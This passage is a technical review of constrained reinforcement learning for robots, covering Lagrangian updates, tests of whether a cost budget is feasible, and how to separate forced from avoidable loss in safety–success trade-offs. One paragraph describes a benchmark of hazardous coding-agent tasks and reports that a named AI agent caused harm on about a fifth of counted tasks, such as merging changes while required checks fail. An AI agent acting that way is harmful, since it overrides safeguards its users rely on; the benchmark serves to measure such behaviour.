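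Other methods keep λ and are designed to stop it from oscillating. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced extra terms in the λ update that react to the latest excess cost and its trend. Under the ordinary update, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, and by then it is high enough to push the cost well below the budget. In the paper's tests, the extra terms damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations.

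A damped λ would help in the cramped kitchens, because the robot would spend less time standing still between attempts and would be less likely to lose the skill. On rubble, λ still rises by 0.007 per update, because the running total of past excesses keeps growing while the term for the latest excess stays constant and the term for the trend is zero. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* replaces the running total with a weighted average of recent excesses, which would settle at 0.2 on rubble. λ would then level off, which, like a cap, would hide the fact that the budget is impossible.

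Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adjust the strength of the correction to how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. While the policy is over budget, they add this term to λ:

α × (cost − budget) / (size of the cost gradient)²

The cost gradient measures how strongly small changes to the network affect the cost, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the policy should return to its budget. CSPO corrects more strongly when the cost barely responds to these changes, and more gently when it responds sharply, to avoid overshooting. On a one-legged hopping robot with a budget of 25, ordinary Lagrangian training earned a reward of 607 at a cost of 22.6, while CSPO earned 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, so much of the lower reward was avoidable. The theory assumes that some policy meets the budget with room to spare, and it caps λ. On rubble, the cost gradient would shrink towards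 zero near c_min, so the correction would become very strong where no correction can help. CSPO bounds and smooths the correction, which would keep it from growing without limit.

### Loosening the budget for a while

An untrained robot usually breaks every limit, and strict enforcement can then prevent it from learning anything. In the legged-robot experiments in *CaT* (2024), a method that ended each episode at the first violation failed to teach the robot to walk at all. The researchers suspect that the robot always broke some limit at the start and so never received useful feedback.

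Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, avoid this by giving each update its own limit:

working limit = the larger of the true limit and (current cost + α × true limit)

Here α is a fixed fraction of the true limit, and it sets how far the working limit sits above the robot's current cost. With a true limit of 0.1 and α = 0.5, a robot with a cost of 1 gets a working limit of 1.05. When its cost falls to 0.6, the working limit falls to 0.65, and once the cost is below 0.05, the true limit applies. The policy is therefore always inside its working limit, as the training method requires, and a penalty that grows steeply near the limit keeps pushing the cost down. The researchers trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot this way, with more than ten limits on quantities such as joint torque and foot slip.

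On rubble, the same rule would stop at a cost of 0.3 and a working limit of 0.35. Each update would have a solution and no multiplier would diverge, yet the robot would fall three times as often as the true limit allows. So engineers who use this rule have to compare the final working limit with the true one.

Other methods change the budget on a schedule. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the policy extra budget early on and shrink the extra to almost nothing by the end. They argue that a robot under strict limits from the start may settle for a long detour around the obstacles, while looser limits let it first find the direct path and then learn to follow it without collisions.

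In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) instead start with a strict budget and raise it to the target, because they found that strict budgets led to smaller bursts of cost during training. Smaller bursts matter most when the robot trains in the real world, where a collision does damage. A looser start is more attractive in simulation, where early collisions are harmless. Their method assumes that the robot can solve the task at every budget in the schedule. In the cramped kitchens, a schedule that began at a budget of 0.1 would break this assumption, and the robot might learn to stand still before the budget rose.

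A schedule changes how training proceeds but not c_min or c_succ(σ), which depend on the robot and its task, so the final budget is as impossible or as compatible as before. On rubble, a budget that shrank slowly from 1 to 0.1 would give the robot time to learn to cross. Once the budget fell below 0.3, λ would start to climb steadily, and if training continued, the reward would lose its influence again. Only a permanently higher budget would prevent that.

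Temporarily loosening a task-failing budget can still help. If the budget in the cramped kitchens starts at 6 and shrinks to 2, the robot can learn the route past the plates before it has to limit its attempts. It may then reach the 40% success rate that a budget of 2 allows, whereas a robot trained at 2 from the start might have stopped trying. If the budget shrinks slowly enough for the policy to keep up, the success rate should begin to drop at a budget of about 5, which is the cost of succeeding every time.

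## How to test feasibility before training

All of these signs appear only after at least one training run. Engineers can test some budgets beforehand, but a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a robot once takes the cup without touching a glass, and the scene always responds in the same way, a safe method exists, because the robot can repeat the same movements. Even after a thousand failures, a safe method may still exist among the movements the robot never tried. To prove that none exists, a search must rule out every possible policy.

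When the environment is partly random, one safe success may be luck, so engineers have to run the same policy many times and average its cost. An average within the budget can show that the budget is compatible with the task. If every policy tested exceeds the budget on average, the budget may still be feasible, because an untested policy could meet it.

### A linear programme for small models

An exhaustive search is possible when a task has few states and engineers know all the probabilities. The unknowns are frequencies. Write q_t(s, a) for the probability that the robot is in state s at time step t and takes action a. These numbers describe a real policy if they meet three conditions, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (the 2020 paper of that name) sets out:

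- No frequency is negative.
- At the first step, the frequencies for each state add up to the probability of starting there.
- At every later step, the frequencies for state s add up to the sum of q_{t−1}(s′, a′) × p(s | s′, a′) over all earlier states s′ and actions a′, where p is the probability of moving from s′ to s.

The third condition means that the robot acts from each state exactly as often as it arrives there. Any numbers that meet the conditions can be turned back into a policy: in state s, choose each action in proportion to its frequency. A search over the frequencies is therefore a search over every policy. The expected cost is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so a linear programme can minimise it:

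c_min = smallest possible sum of q_t(s, a) × c(s, a)

c_succ(σ) = the same, with the extra condition that the frequencies of steps that complete the task add up to at least σ

In the hundred kitchens, the robot makes one choice per episode. Let u be the share of episodes in which the kitchen is open and the robot reaches for the cup, and v the share in which the kitchen is cramped and it reaches. Then u is at most 0.8, v is at most 0.2, the success rate is u + v and the cost is 5v. With no required success rate, the smallest cost is 0. With a required rate of 90%, the smallest cost is 0.5, reached at u = 0.8 and v = 0.1.

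Adding a budget of 0.3 leaves the programme with no solution. A solver can prove this by finding a weight for each condition so that the weighted conditions contradict each other. Here, multiplying the conditions on the success rate and the share of open kitchens by 5 gives 5u + 5v ≥ 4.5 and 5u ≤ 4, so 5v must be at least 0.5. But the budget requires 5v to be at most 0.3. Anyone can check this certificate of infeasibility by hand, without trusting the solver.

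A certificate can also indicate how far the limits would have to move. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) treats the frequencies that some policy can produce as one set and the frequencies that the limits permit as another. If the sets do not meet, a flat boundary separates them. The paper's algorithm finds the smallest shift of the limits that would make the sets meet, and the best policy for the shifted limits.

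One test of this method used a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles. A robot had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and 5% of its moves went to a random neighbouring square. One constraint limited collisions, and another required the robot to spend at least 10% of its time at the destination, with later time counting for less. Some policy met both constraints when the collision limit was 0.001 or 0.0002, though the robot took a longer path under the tighter limit. No policy met both at 0.00002. The policy that came closest avoided the obstacles and went to the destination only if it happened to end up nearby. When the required share of time rose to 40%, the closest policy chose at random between a path that was not safe enough and wandering in a clear part of the grid. Since the robot could wander there, 0.00002 was probably a task-failing budget rather than an impossible one.

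On random test models with 5,000 states and 10 actions, a commercial solver took up to 757 seconds and this algorithm took about 11. The braking car's 10,000 grid points are not far beyond that size, but the seven-joint arm's 10²⁸ are far too many. The result also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. A linear programme that used the freezing robot's model of pedestrians, in which nobody ever steps aside, would find a conflict that would not exist in a real crowd.

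### Feasibility under per-episode limits

The linear programme works because an average cost is a sum over frequencies, but a limit on the cost of every episode can't be written that way. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. For example, suppose a home robot goes through a list of optional chores, each with its own value and cost, and either does or skips each one. Choosing the most valuable set of chores within a cost limit is the knapsack problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case of it quickly, and finding one would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none so far.

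Finding even one policy that meets two or more limits is NP-hard. A required minimum value in every episode counts as a second limit, so deciding whether the robot can always reach that minimum within its budget is NP-hard too.

Robot costs are often easier to handle than this, because the difficulty depends on costs having many digits. If each unsafe event costs 1, engineers can add the running total to the state. A limit of 25 then multiplies the number of states by 26, and an ordinary planning algorithm can solve the enlarged problem. McMahan and Zhu's version removes every action that could push the total over the limit and reports "infeasible" if no complete course of action remains. For a single cost, the backward calculation of k, the budget needed from each state, gives the same answer.

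For finely graded costs, McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of limits, including caps on the probability of an accident. It either finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best one within the limits, while exceeding them by at most a small ε, or correctly reports that no policy meets them. A report of infeasibility is conclusive, but a policy that costs more than the budget b and no more than b + ε shows only that a budget of b + ε is feasible, and b itself may or may not be.

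### What learning guarantees assume

Theorems about learning rarely help with this question, because most of them assume Slater's condition, which already implies that the budget is above c_min. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, call the difference ζ (zeta) and prove how much it matters. Take a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and an acceptable error of ε. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of training episodes needed is

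- S × A × H³ / ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε
- S × A × H⁵ / (ε² × ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all

The second number is H²/ζ² times the first. With 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 25 and a c_min of zero, that means 1,600 times as many episodes. Halving ζ quadruples the second number. On the rubble, where c_min is 0.3, a strict budget of 0.35 would need four times as many episodes as a budget of 0.4, and a budget of 0.3 has no guarantee. The strict version of the algorithm also takes ζ as an input, so somebody has to estimate c_min before learning starts.

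Guarantees of safety during learning assume more than Slater's condition. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from a baseline policy that the learner already knows is under budget, because a learner with no information could not avoid violations in its first episodes. The paper's bound on the reward lost during learning grows in proportion to 1/(budget − baseline cost). The kitchen robot could use standing still as its baseline, so this assumption has the same weakness as Slater's condition.

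### Four tests in simulation

For tasks too large for a linear programme, engineers have to rely on tests that can succeed but cannot fail conclusively.

| Test | What a good result shows | What else could explain a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on cost alone | The budget is not impossible | Training stopped above c_min |
| Run a planner that knows the whole scene | The layout and the robot's body allow a safe success | The planner ran out of time |
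| Run the safety checker over demonstrations | Somebody has done the task within the rules | The demonstrators were not trying to follow the rules |
| Sweep one policy over many budgets | At least this success rate is possible at each budget | The training data hold too few cheap successes |

Cost-only training gives an upper bound on c_min if engineers measure the cost over enough test episodes. To be 95% confident that a walking robot falls in fewer than 1% of episodes, engineers need to see it complete 299 episodes in a row without a fall.

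They can adapt the same test to estimate the cost of success by adding a penalty for each failed episode. In the kitchens, when the penalty is below 5, the robot still doesn't move in cramped kitchens under the lowest-cost policy. With a penalty of 10, it takes the route past the plates every time, and the policy's cost excluding penalties is 1.0, which is c_succ(100%). On a real task, training with each penalty gives one policy, whose measured cost is an upper bound on the lowest cost of reaching its success rate. This bound is a sounder basis for a budget than a fixed fraction of an earlier policy's cost, which Zhang and colleagues used.

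Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train a network to estimate the lowest future cost from each state and action, separately from any reward. An action is allowed if the estimate is no more than the budget, so the same network works for every budget. They train the network on recorded data, including ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be unacceptable. But a low estimate is weaker evidence of feasibility than a low cost measured in test episodes, because the network may be wrong.

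The planner in the second test receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, including the glass behind the jug, so its success does not prove that a policy with one camera could succeed. Suppose the planner finds a safe path in 41 of 50 randomly drawn scenes (82%). The 95% confidence interval for the share of all such scenes it can solve is about 69% to 90%. The feasible share is at least as large, so 69% is a cautious lower bound for it too. The 90% is an upper bound only for this planner, since a better one might solve all 50.

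The easiest test is to run the safety checker on the demonstrations, since most vision-language-action policies learn from recordings that already exist. One recording that passes shows that its scene allows a safe success, at least when a person controls the robot and sees the room with their own eyes. If none of 200 recordings passes, the demonstrators' rate of safe success is probably below 1.5%, but a more careful demonstrator might do better. Watching some of the violations can also reveal a cost rule that needs changing.

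The fourth test replaces many training runs with one. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network on recorded episodes. The network takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, so engineers can change the target cost later without retraining. The paper proves a bound on how far the results can stray from the targets. The bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the share of recorded episodes with the target reward and cost. It is small if one recording in ten meets the targets, and more than 80 times larger if only one in 1,000 does. A drop in success at low budgets could therefore come from the task itself or from having too few recordings that meet the targets.

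Under an average budget, the best achievable success rate is a concave function of the budget, so engineers can check a sweep for avoidable losses without training anything new. Suppose the swept policy succeeds in 80% of episodes at a cost of 0, in 81% at 0.25 and in 100% at 1. If the robot used the last behaviour in a quarter of its episodes and the first in the rest, it would succeed in 85% at an average cost of 0.25. At least 4 percentage points of the loss at that budget are therefore avoidable.

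### Proofs that no path exists

The planner leaves nine of the 50 scenes unsolved. Most planners for robot arms try random postures and link those that avoid collisions. They are likely to find a path eventually if one exists, but they can search forever if none does, so researchers set a time limit. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) needed scenes known to be infeasible for their tests in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, and they accepted 30 minutes of failed search as strong evidence that a scene had no path.

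A proof that a robot arm cannot reach its goal has to show that every path there is blocked. Six joint angles describe each posture of a six-joint arm, so each posture is a point in a six-dimensional space. The postures in which the arm hits something form a forbidden region of that space. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) defines an infeasibility proof as a closed surface that lies entirely inside the forbidden region and separates the start from the goal. An arm cannot jump between postures, so any movement to the goal would have to cross the surface and cause a collision.

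Their algorithm runs alongside an ordinary planner until it finds either a path or a proof that none exists. It trains a classifier to separate the planner's sampled postures that are connected to the start or the goal from the rest, and uses the classifier's boundary as a candidate for a surface that blocks every path. It then cuts the surface into small pieces and checks them for collisions. Any collision-free points go back to the planner and the classifier, which adjusts the surface. In two scenes with six-joint arms, one of which had to reach into a shelf, the algorithm took just under a minute on average.

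Rath and colleagues instead trace the edges of the obstacles and record which object causes each part of the barrier. Their method took 3 to 7 seconds for arms with four joints and up to 4.4 minutes for five, and ran out of memory with six. If its tracing steps are too large, it can skip over a narrow gap and wrongly report a barrier. Both methods treat the objects as fixed, so a proof does not apply to a robot that could move the plates first.

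Suppose engineers prove that four of the nine unsolved scenes are infeasible. Then between 41 and 46 of the 50 scenes are feasible. Allowing for random sampling, between about 69% and 97% of all scenes are feasible.

### The fewest objects to ignore

If no safe path exists, engineers may want to find the smallest set of obstacles whose removal would open one. Hauser (2013) studies this problem in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*.

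Imagine a gripper that slides across a table one square at a time, up, down, left or right, from B1 to a cup at B5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | free | tray | tray | tray | free |
| B | start | vase | free | box | cup |
| C | free | bowl | free | lamp | free |

*An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) describes a simple way to check maps like this one by dividing the free squares into connected regions and seeing whether the start and the goal are in the same region. From B1 the gripper can reach only A1 and C1. Every route to the cup has to pass through column 2, which is full, and this proves that the gripper can't reach the cup.

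Removing the vase lets the gripper into column 3, but column 4 still blocks it. Removing the tray opens all of row A, so only one object has to be removed. A search for the route with the fewest occupied squares would miss this, because it would choose row B, where two different objects occupy two squares, over row A, where the tray occupies three. Whether entering a square adds another object to remove depends on which objects the route has already crossed, which makes the problem much harder than finding a shortest path. Rath and colleagues' method would list all five objects here, because together they form the barriers around the start and the cup. Rath and colleagues do not claim that it finds the smallest set.

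The lowest cost of completing the task depends on how cost is counted. If the gripper can push through objects and incurs a cost of 1 for each one it disturbs, the lowest cost of reaching the cup is 1, so a budget of 0 is task-failing and a budget of 1 is compatible. If it instead incurs a cost of 1 for each occupied square it enters, the lowest cost is 2, and a budget of 1 becomes task-failing.

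The general minimum constraint removal problem is NP-hard, as the title of *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* suggests. In *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics*, Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023) prove that it stays NP-hard even when each obstacle overlaps only a few others. They also show that, on a flat map with n obstacles that have no holes, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if fewer than (n + 1)/3 obstacles need to be removed. With 20 objects on a table, this covers every case in which moving six or fewer is enough.

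### Solvability labels and twin tasks

Engineers can use these tests to label each scene before they evaluate any policy. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) labels tasks in advance for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs. Each of its 212 tasks contains a hazard, and the designers decide beforehand whether an agent can complete the task safely with the permissions, information and resources it has. Any verified harm counts as a failure, whatever else the agent achieves. If a safe solution exists, a harmless run is recorded as completed or incomplete. If none exists, the agent should stop, and a harmless run is recorded as stopped.

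Each task also has a twin with the same work and no hazard. For example, if a task asks an agent to merge a code change while a required check keeps failing, the checks pass in the twin. A task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts, so an agent cannot look safe just because it can't do the work. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins. It caused harm in at least one of four attempts on 20.9% of the tasks that counted.

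The labels come from the design process, not from proofs. Each task's plan includes a safe route and a harmful one, and if no tested agent avoided the harm, the designers checked whether the safe route took an unreasonable amount of effort. Robot engineers could support their labels with stronger evidence by marking a scene as solvable if a planner finds a path, unsolvable without contact if a separating surface rules one out, and unknown otherwise. Of the 50 scenes, this gives 41 solvable, four unsolvable without contact and five unknown.

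The twin of a shelf scene would be the same shelf without the wine glasses. A robot that cannot take the cup from that shelf has a problem other than safety. Requiring four successes in four attempts would be too strict for most robots. A robot that succeeds in 90% of attempts would pass on only 66% of twins, and one that succeeds in half would pass on 6%. More attempts and a lower threshold would keep more scenes in the test. Engineers should still label scenes as solvable or unsolvable before they see the results, because afterward they may be tempted to call a scene unsolvable when their own policy failed in it.

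## What reported trade-offs between success and safety mix together

Researchers who add a cost budget to a robot's training usually compare a policy trained for the task alone with one trained under the budget. If the second policy succeeds less often, some of the drop may be unavoidable for any policy that stays within the budget, and the rest is success that this particular policy could have achieved within the budget but didn't. Readers tend to treat the whole drop as a loss that safety requires.

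### Forced and avoidable loss

The best success rate at budget b, S*(b), separates the two parts:

forced loss = baseline success − S*(b)

avoidable loss = S*(b) − success of the policy trained under the budget

Suppose engineers train a policy for the hundred kitchens without a budget, and it succeeds in 95% of episodes. With a budget of 0.5, their policy succeeds in 62%, a drop of 33 percentage points. Since S*(0.5) is 90%, the budget makes 5 points of that drop unavoidable, and a better policy could recover the other 28.

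The engineers measure the 95% and the 62% by running the two policies and counting successes. They cannot measure the 90% this way because it describes the best of all possible policies. In the kitchens it can be calculated with arithmetic, but papers on robot learning almost never estimate it. Without that estimate, the 33-point gap could be entirely forced or entirely avoidable.

The policy's average cost also affects how the avoidable points can be recovered. If the 62% policy has an average cost of 0.3, the best success rate at that cost is 86%. So 24 of the 28 avoidable points are lost because the policy succeeds less often than it could at a cost of 0.3, and the other 4 because it doesn't use the full budget. A lower Lagrange multiplier λ might recover the 4 points, but recovering the 24 requires a better policy.

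The baseline may also be weak. If it had succeeded in only 85% of episodes, the formula would give a forced loss of −5, so a policy could meet the budget without succeeding less often than that baseline. A paper can therefore report no drop in success despite a large avoidable loss, because both policies may be far below what the robot could do.

Even when S*(b) is unknown, the success rate of any policy that stays within the budget is a lower limit for it. If a second team trains a policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes at a cost of 0.5, the first team's avoidable loss is at least 18 points and its forced loss is at most 15. Finding better policies can only reduce that upper limit on the forced loss. To show that some of the loss is forced, researchers need a proof that no policy within the budget does better, such as the certificate from a linear programme.

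### One learning method at many budgets

Spoor and colleagues tried to measure the whole curve of reward against cost for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, and with the two automatic λ updates at two budgets per task. With ten random starts for each setting, the study took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps and about 57,000 processor core-hours, which helps explain why few papers measure the whole curve.

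In one of the tasks, SafetyPointGoal1, a small robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazardous areas, and a new goal appears each time it arrives. There is no success rate. The reward grows with the number of goals reached and with progress towards the next one, so the split has to use reward in place of success. With the ordinary λ update, the four navigation tasks gave these results:

| Task | Reward at budget 10 | Cost | Reward at budget 25 | Cost |
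|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals (PointGoal1) | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| Drive in circles (PointCircle1) | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.8 | 19.9 |
| Press buttons (PointButton1) | 0.5 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| Push a box (PointPush1) | 0.6 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 25.4 |

On PointGoal1, cutting the budget from 25 to 10 reduced the reward by 71%, but on the circle task the same cut made no clear difference. The other λ update, which also reacts to the latest violation, seemed to avoid the loss on PointGoal1, with a reward of 22.3 at budget 10, but its cost was 27.5, nearly three times the budget.

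The 71% drop in reward may overstate how much the robot must give up for safety, because there are reasons to think the best possible curve is higher than the measured one. One reason is that the robot could mix policies. A parked robot earns no reward on PointGoal1 and has no cost, because it starts clear of the hazards. If the robot used the budget-25 policy in 39% of episodes and stayed parked in the rest, it would earn about 8.9 at an average cost of 10. The policy trained for a budget of 10 earned 6.6. The ten runs varied enough that chance may explain part of this gap.

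The results for two walking robots also suggest that some trained policies fall short of the best possible trade-off. For the one-legged hopper, measured reward rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. The best possible curve is concave, so it cannot become steeper as the budget grows. Unless the second steep stretch is an effect of noise or smoothing, a mixture of low-cost and high-cost policies would beat some of the policies in between. For the four-legged "ant", the policy trained at a budget of 400 earned a reward of 2,727, while the one trained at a budget of 25 earned 3,387 at a cost of 27.8. That cost is also within the budget of 400, so the policy trained at 400 fell at least 660 short of the best possible reward.

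Spoor and colleagues add that their curves apply to PPO, the learning algorithm they used. In preliminary tests, another common algorithm, SAC, gave curves of a different shape. The best possible curve depends on the robot and the task, not the algorithm, so at least one set of curves must fall short of it.

### Learned models and near-zero cost

A robot can sometimes keep its cost low without giving up reward. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change and what reward and cost will follow. The robot used these predictions to improve its policy or to compare possible actions before moving. With only camera images as input, it matched the reward of DreamerV3, a similar method with no safety limit, at almost zero cost in PointGoal1 and the box-pushing task.

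SafeDreamer and DreamerV3 were also compared in two racing simulators. In one, a car incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which a wheel skidded. DreamerV3 earned a reward of 775 at a cost of 580, while SafeDreamer earned 763 at a cost of 0.04. A near-zero skidding budget therefore forces a loss of at most about 1.5% compared with DreamerV3. In the other simulator, where the car had to avoid barriers and fences, DreamerV3 earned 32.2 at a cost of 56.4, while SafeDreamer earned 25.3 at a cost of 0.43. SafeDreamer's reward was 21% lower, and these two results don't show how much of that loss a better policy could recover at a similarly low cost.

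Huang and colleagues used a budget of 2 when training on camera images because a network that estimates cost rarely outputs exactly zero, even when the robot is completely safe. With a budget of zero, the planner can then reject every plan, and learning stalls. An engineer who saw this might conclude that the budget was impossible to meet, although a parked robot would meet it.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, a method that combines a world model with a cautious policy. At every step the robot considers a plan three steps long. It follows the plan only if the model predicts that the plan will earn at least as much reward as the cautious policy and incur no more cost. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy.

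In tests of planners with a fixed cost limit, the predicted long-term cost was high early in training because the policy was still unsafe, so nearly every plan exceeded a strict limit. The robot barely explored, and its reward started to rise only after the predicted cost had fallen below the limit. The reward in those runs was low because of how the planner applied the limit during learning.

After 5 million training steps on PointGoal1, SPOWL reached a reward of 26.9 with a cost of 1.5. The same kind of world model without any safety limit reached a reward of 27.5 with a cost of 52.3.

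### Matching the experiments

Comparing SPOWL's 26.9 with the 6.6 that Spoor and colleagues measured at a budget of 10 is meaningful only if the two experiments are alike.

The task has the same name in both papers, and both apply the budget to the total cost of an episode. Latyshev and colleagues gave every method readings from the robot's own body and from simulated distance sensors. Huang and colleagues used front and rear cameras in most of their tests and changed how the robot's state was encoded in the others. A robot with different sensors can have a different best possible curve, so their results are weaker evidence about what Spoor and colleagues' robot could have done.

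Latyshev and colleagues also trained a Lagrangian policy on PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, and it earned a reward of 14.5 after 5 million steps. Spoor and colleagues' Lagrangian policy earned 22.8 after 35 million steps, seven times as many. Other settings differed too, but much of this gap probably comes from training time. SPOWL had the shorter training, so longer training does not explain its higher reward.

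The units of cost are less certain. Latyshev and colleagues mention episodes of 200 steps in a footnote, while Safety-Gymnasium episodes usually last 1,000. If each of their steps covers five simulator steps but counts at most one violation, a cost of 1.5 could be as much as 7.5 on the usual scale, still within a budget of 10. Rewards seem to be on the same scale in both papers, since the least constrained policies earn around 25 in each.

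If the tasks do match, a policy exists that earns a reward of about 26.9 within a cost budget of 10. On PointGoal1, the reward fell by 20.9, from 27.5 without a limit to 6.6 under Spoor and colleagues' Lagrangian training. With matching tasks, the budget forces at most 0.6 of that drop, and the other 20.3 or more was avoidable and came from the limits of the learning method.

The same calculation on SPOWL's other tasks gives much looser bounds. The last column shows the largest share of the baseline's reward that a robot could have to give up to stay within a budget equal to SPOWL's cost.

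| Task | Reward without a limit | Cost | SPOWL reward | Cost | Largest possible forced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 27.5 | 52.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 2% |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 20.8 | 34.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Car, goals | 34.8 | 51.2 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Doggo (legged robot), goals | 27.9 | 72.6 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 32% |
| Ant (legged robot), goals | 61.0 | 70.9 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 36% |
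| Point robot, goals with more hazards | 27.4 | 179.0 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 50% |
| Point robot, buttons among moving obstacles | 33.4 | 103.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 70% |

The loss that safety actually requires could be anywhere from zero to these figures. Moving obstacles may well create a genuine conflict in the button task, but a method that earned a return of 20 at the same cost would cut the 70% loss to 40%.

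Older methods can also lose reward without becoming safer. Latyshev and colleagues trained the Lagrangian method with cost budgets of 25 and 2. On the box-pushing task, the looser budget gave a reward of 4.4 at a cost of 24.2, and the stricter one gave a reward of 1.5 at a cost of 33.5, although the runs varied widely. The stricter budget also gave lower reward and higher cost on the button task and, by a small margin, on the goal task with more hazards.

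A method's score can also depend on who runs it. Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer on PointGoal1 with distance sensors, and it earned a reward of 12.0 at a cost of 10.3. On the ant task it could not start collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's episodes may end earlier, so a reward near zero there reflects a mismatch between the software and the task.

### When every method does badly

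In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the cost budget to zero and compared their method with ten others on harder versions of the navigation tasks. They trained each policy for 20 million steps.

In one small example, constrained policy optimization loses reward unnecessarily. The example can be pictured as a robot that can stay in the hall or enter a kitchen that contains a stack of plates. Once inside, it can brush past the plates, which has a cost, or go round them, which has no cost and earns the reward. The best policy always enters and goes round the plates.

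An untrained robot enters half the time and sometimes brushes the plates. Constrained policy optimization then reduces the cost as fast as it can. Entering more often would raise the cost as long as there is any chance of touching the plates, so the probability of entering never rises above one half. The final policy can earn at most half of the best possible reward, even though another policy could earn all of it within the budget of zero.

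Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75% in their main tests) of the largest cost reduction that update could make, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They prove that, for tasks with finitely many states, an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward at that cost.

The trained version did not do as well on the goal task with more hazards. It earned a reward of 2.4 at an average cost of 18, and completed 68% of episodes without a violation. Constrained policy optimization had no violations in 86% of episodes, but its reward was −1.5 at an average cost of 9.3. A negative reward means that the robot tended to move away from its goals. Three other methods also had clearly negative rewards, at costs between 8.7 and 18. A robot that stayed parked would have had a higher reward and a lower cost than all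 four of these methods.

The eleven methods that struggle with the same task all learn directly from trial and error, without a world model, so their difficulty may come from shared weaknesses rather than from the task. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the remaining violations come partly from noisy estimates and from a cost signal that appears only when the robot touches a hazard. On their button task, the reward and the cost were still improving after a training run more than twice as long as the standard one.

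SPOWL earned a reward of 13.7 on the same goal task at a reported cost of 4.8, after a quarter of the training steps. If its cost was really lower than that of Wagner and colleagues' policy, their policy's reward was far from the best possible. But the units are uncertain, and if SPOWL's cost has to be multiplied by five to match, it becomes 24, above their policy's 18.

### Home robots under a cost budget

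The clearest figures for VLA policies come from Safety-CHORES, the simulated homes of Zhang and colleagues. They compared a policy trained only for task success, one trained with a fixed penalty on cost, and one trained under a budget:

| Task | Task only | Fixed penalty | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
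| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The policy trained under a budget had a lower cost and a slightly higher success rate than the baseline on every task, so there is no drop in success to divide among possible causes. Reaching costs of 1.9, 0.4 and 8.1 required no loss of success relative to this baseline.

The middle column shows how a single comparison can mislead. On the fetching task, the fixed penalty lowered success by 15.5 points. If Zhang and colleagues had reported only this comparison, readers could have concluded that safer fetching requires losing 15.5 points of success. But the budget-trained policy was both safer and more successful, so the whole drop was avoidable.

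Another of their experiments shows the same effect for training scenes. They used the same method to train a policy on object finding, but in simplified one-room scenes without narrow corners, fragile objects or other hazards. It succeeded in 64.5% of episodes at a cost of 5.0. That success rate is 17.7 points below the 82.2% baseline, but the policy trained in the full scenes reached 86.5% at less than half the cost. Only the training scenes differed, so a loss of at least 22 points was avoidable.

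### The budget and the remaining cost

Zhang and colleagues' rule of setting each budget at a fifth of the baseline's cost avoids an arbitrary number, but it makes the limit looser when the baseline's cost is higher. Two other policies in their comparison found objects in 80.4% and 81.5% of episodes, about as often as the baseline, but at costs of 9.2 and 23.5. The rule would turn those costs into budgets of about 1.8 and 4.7. The trained policy's cost of 1.85 would slightly exceed the first budget and be far below the second.

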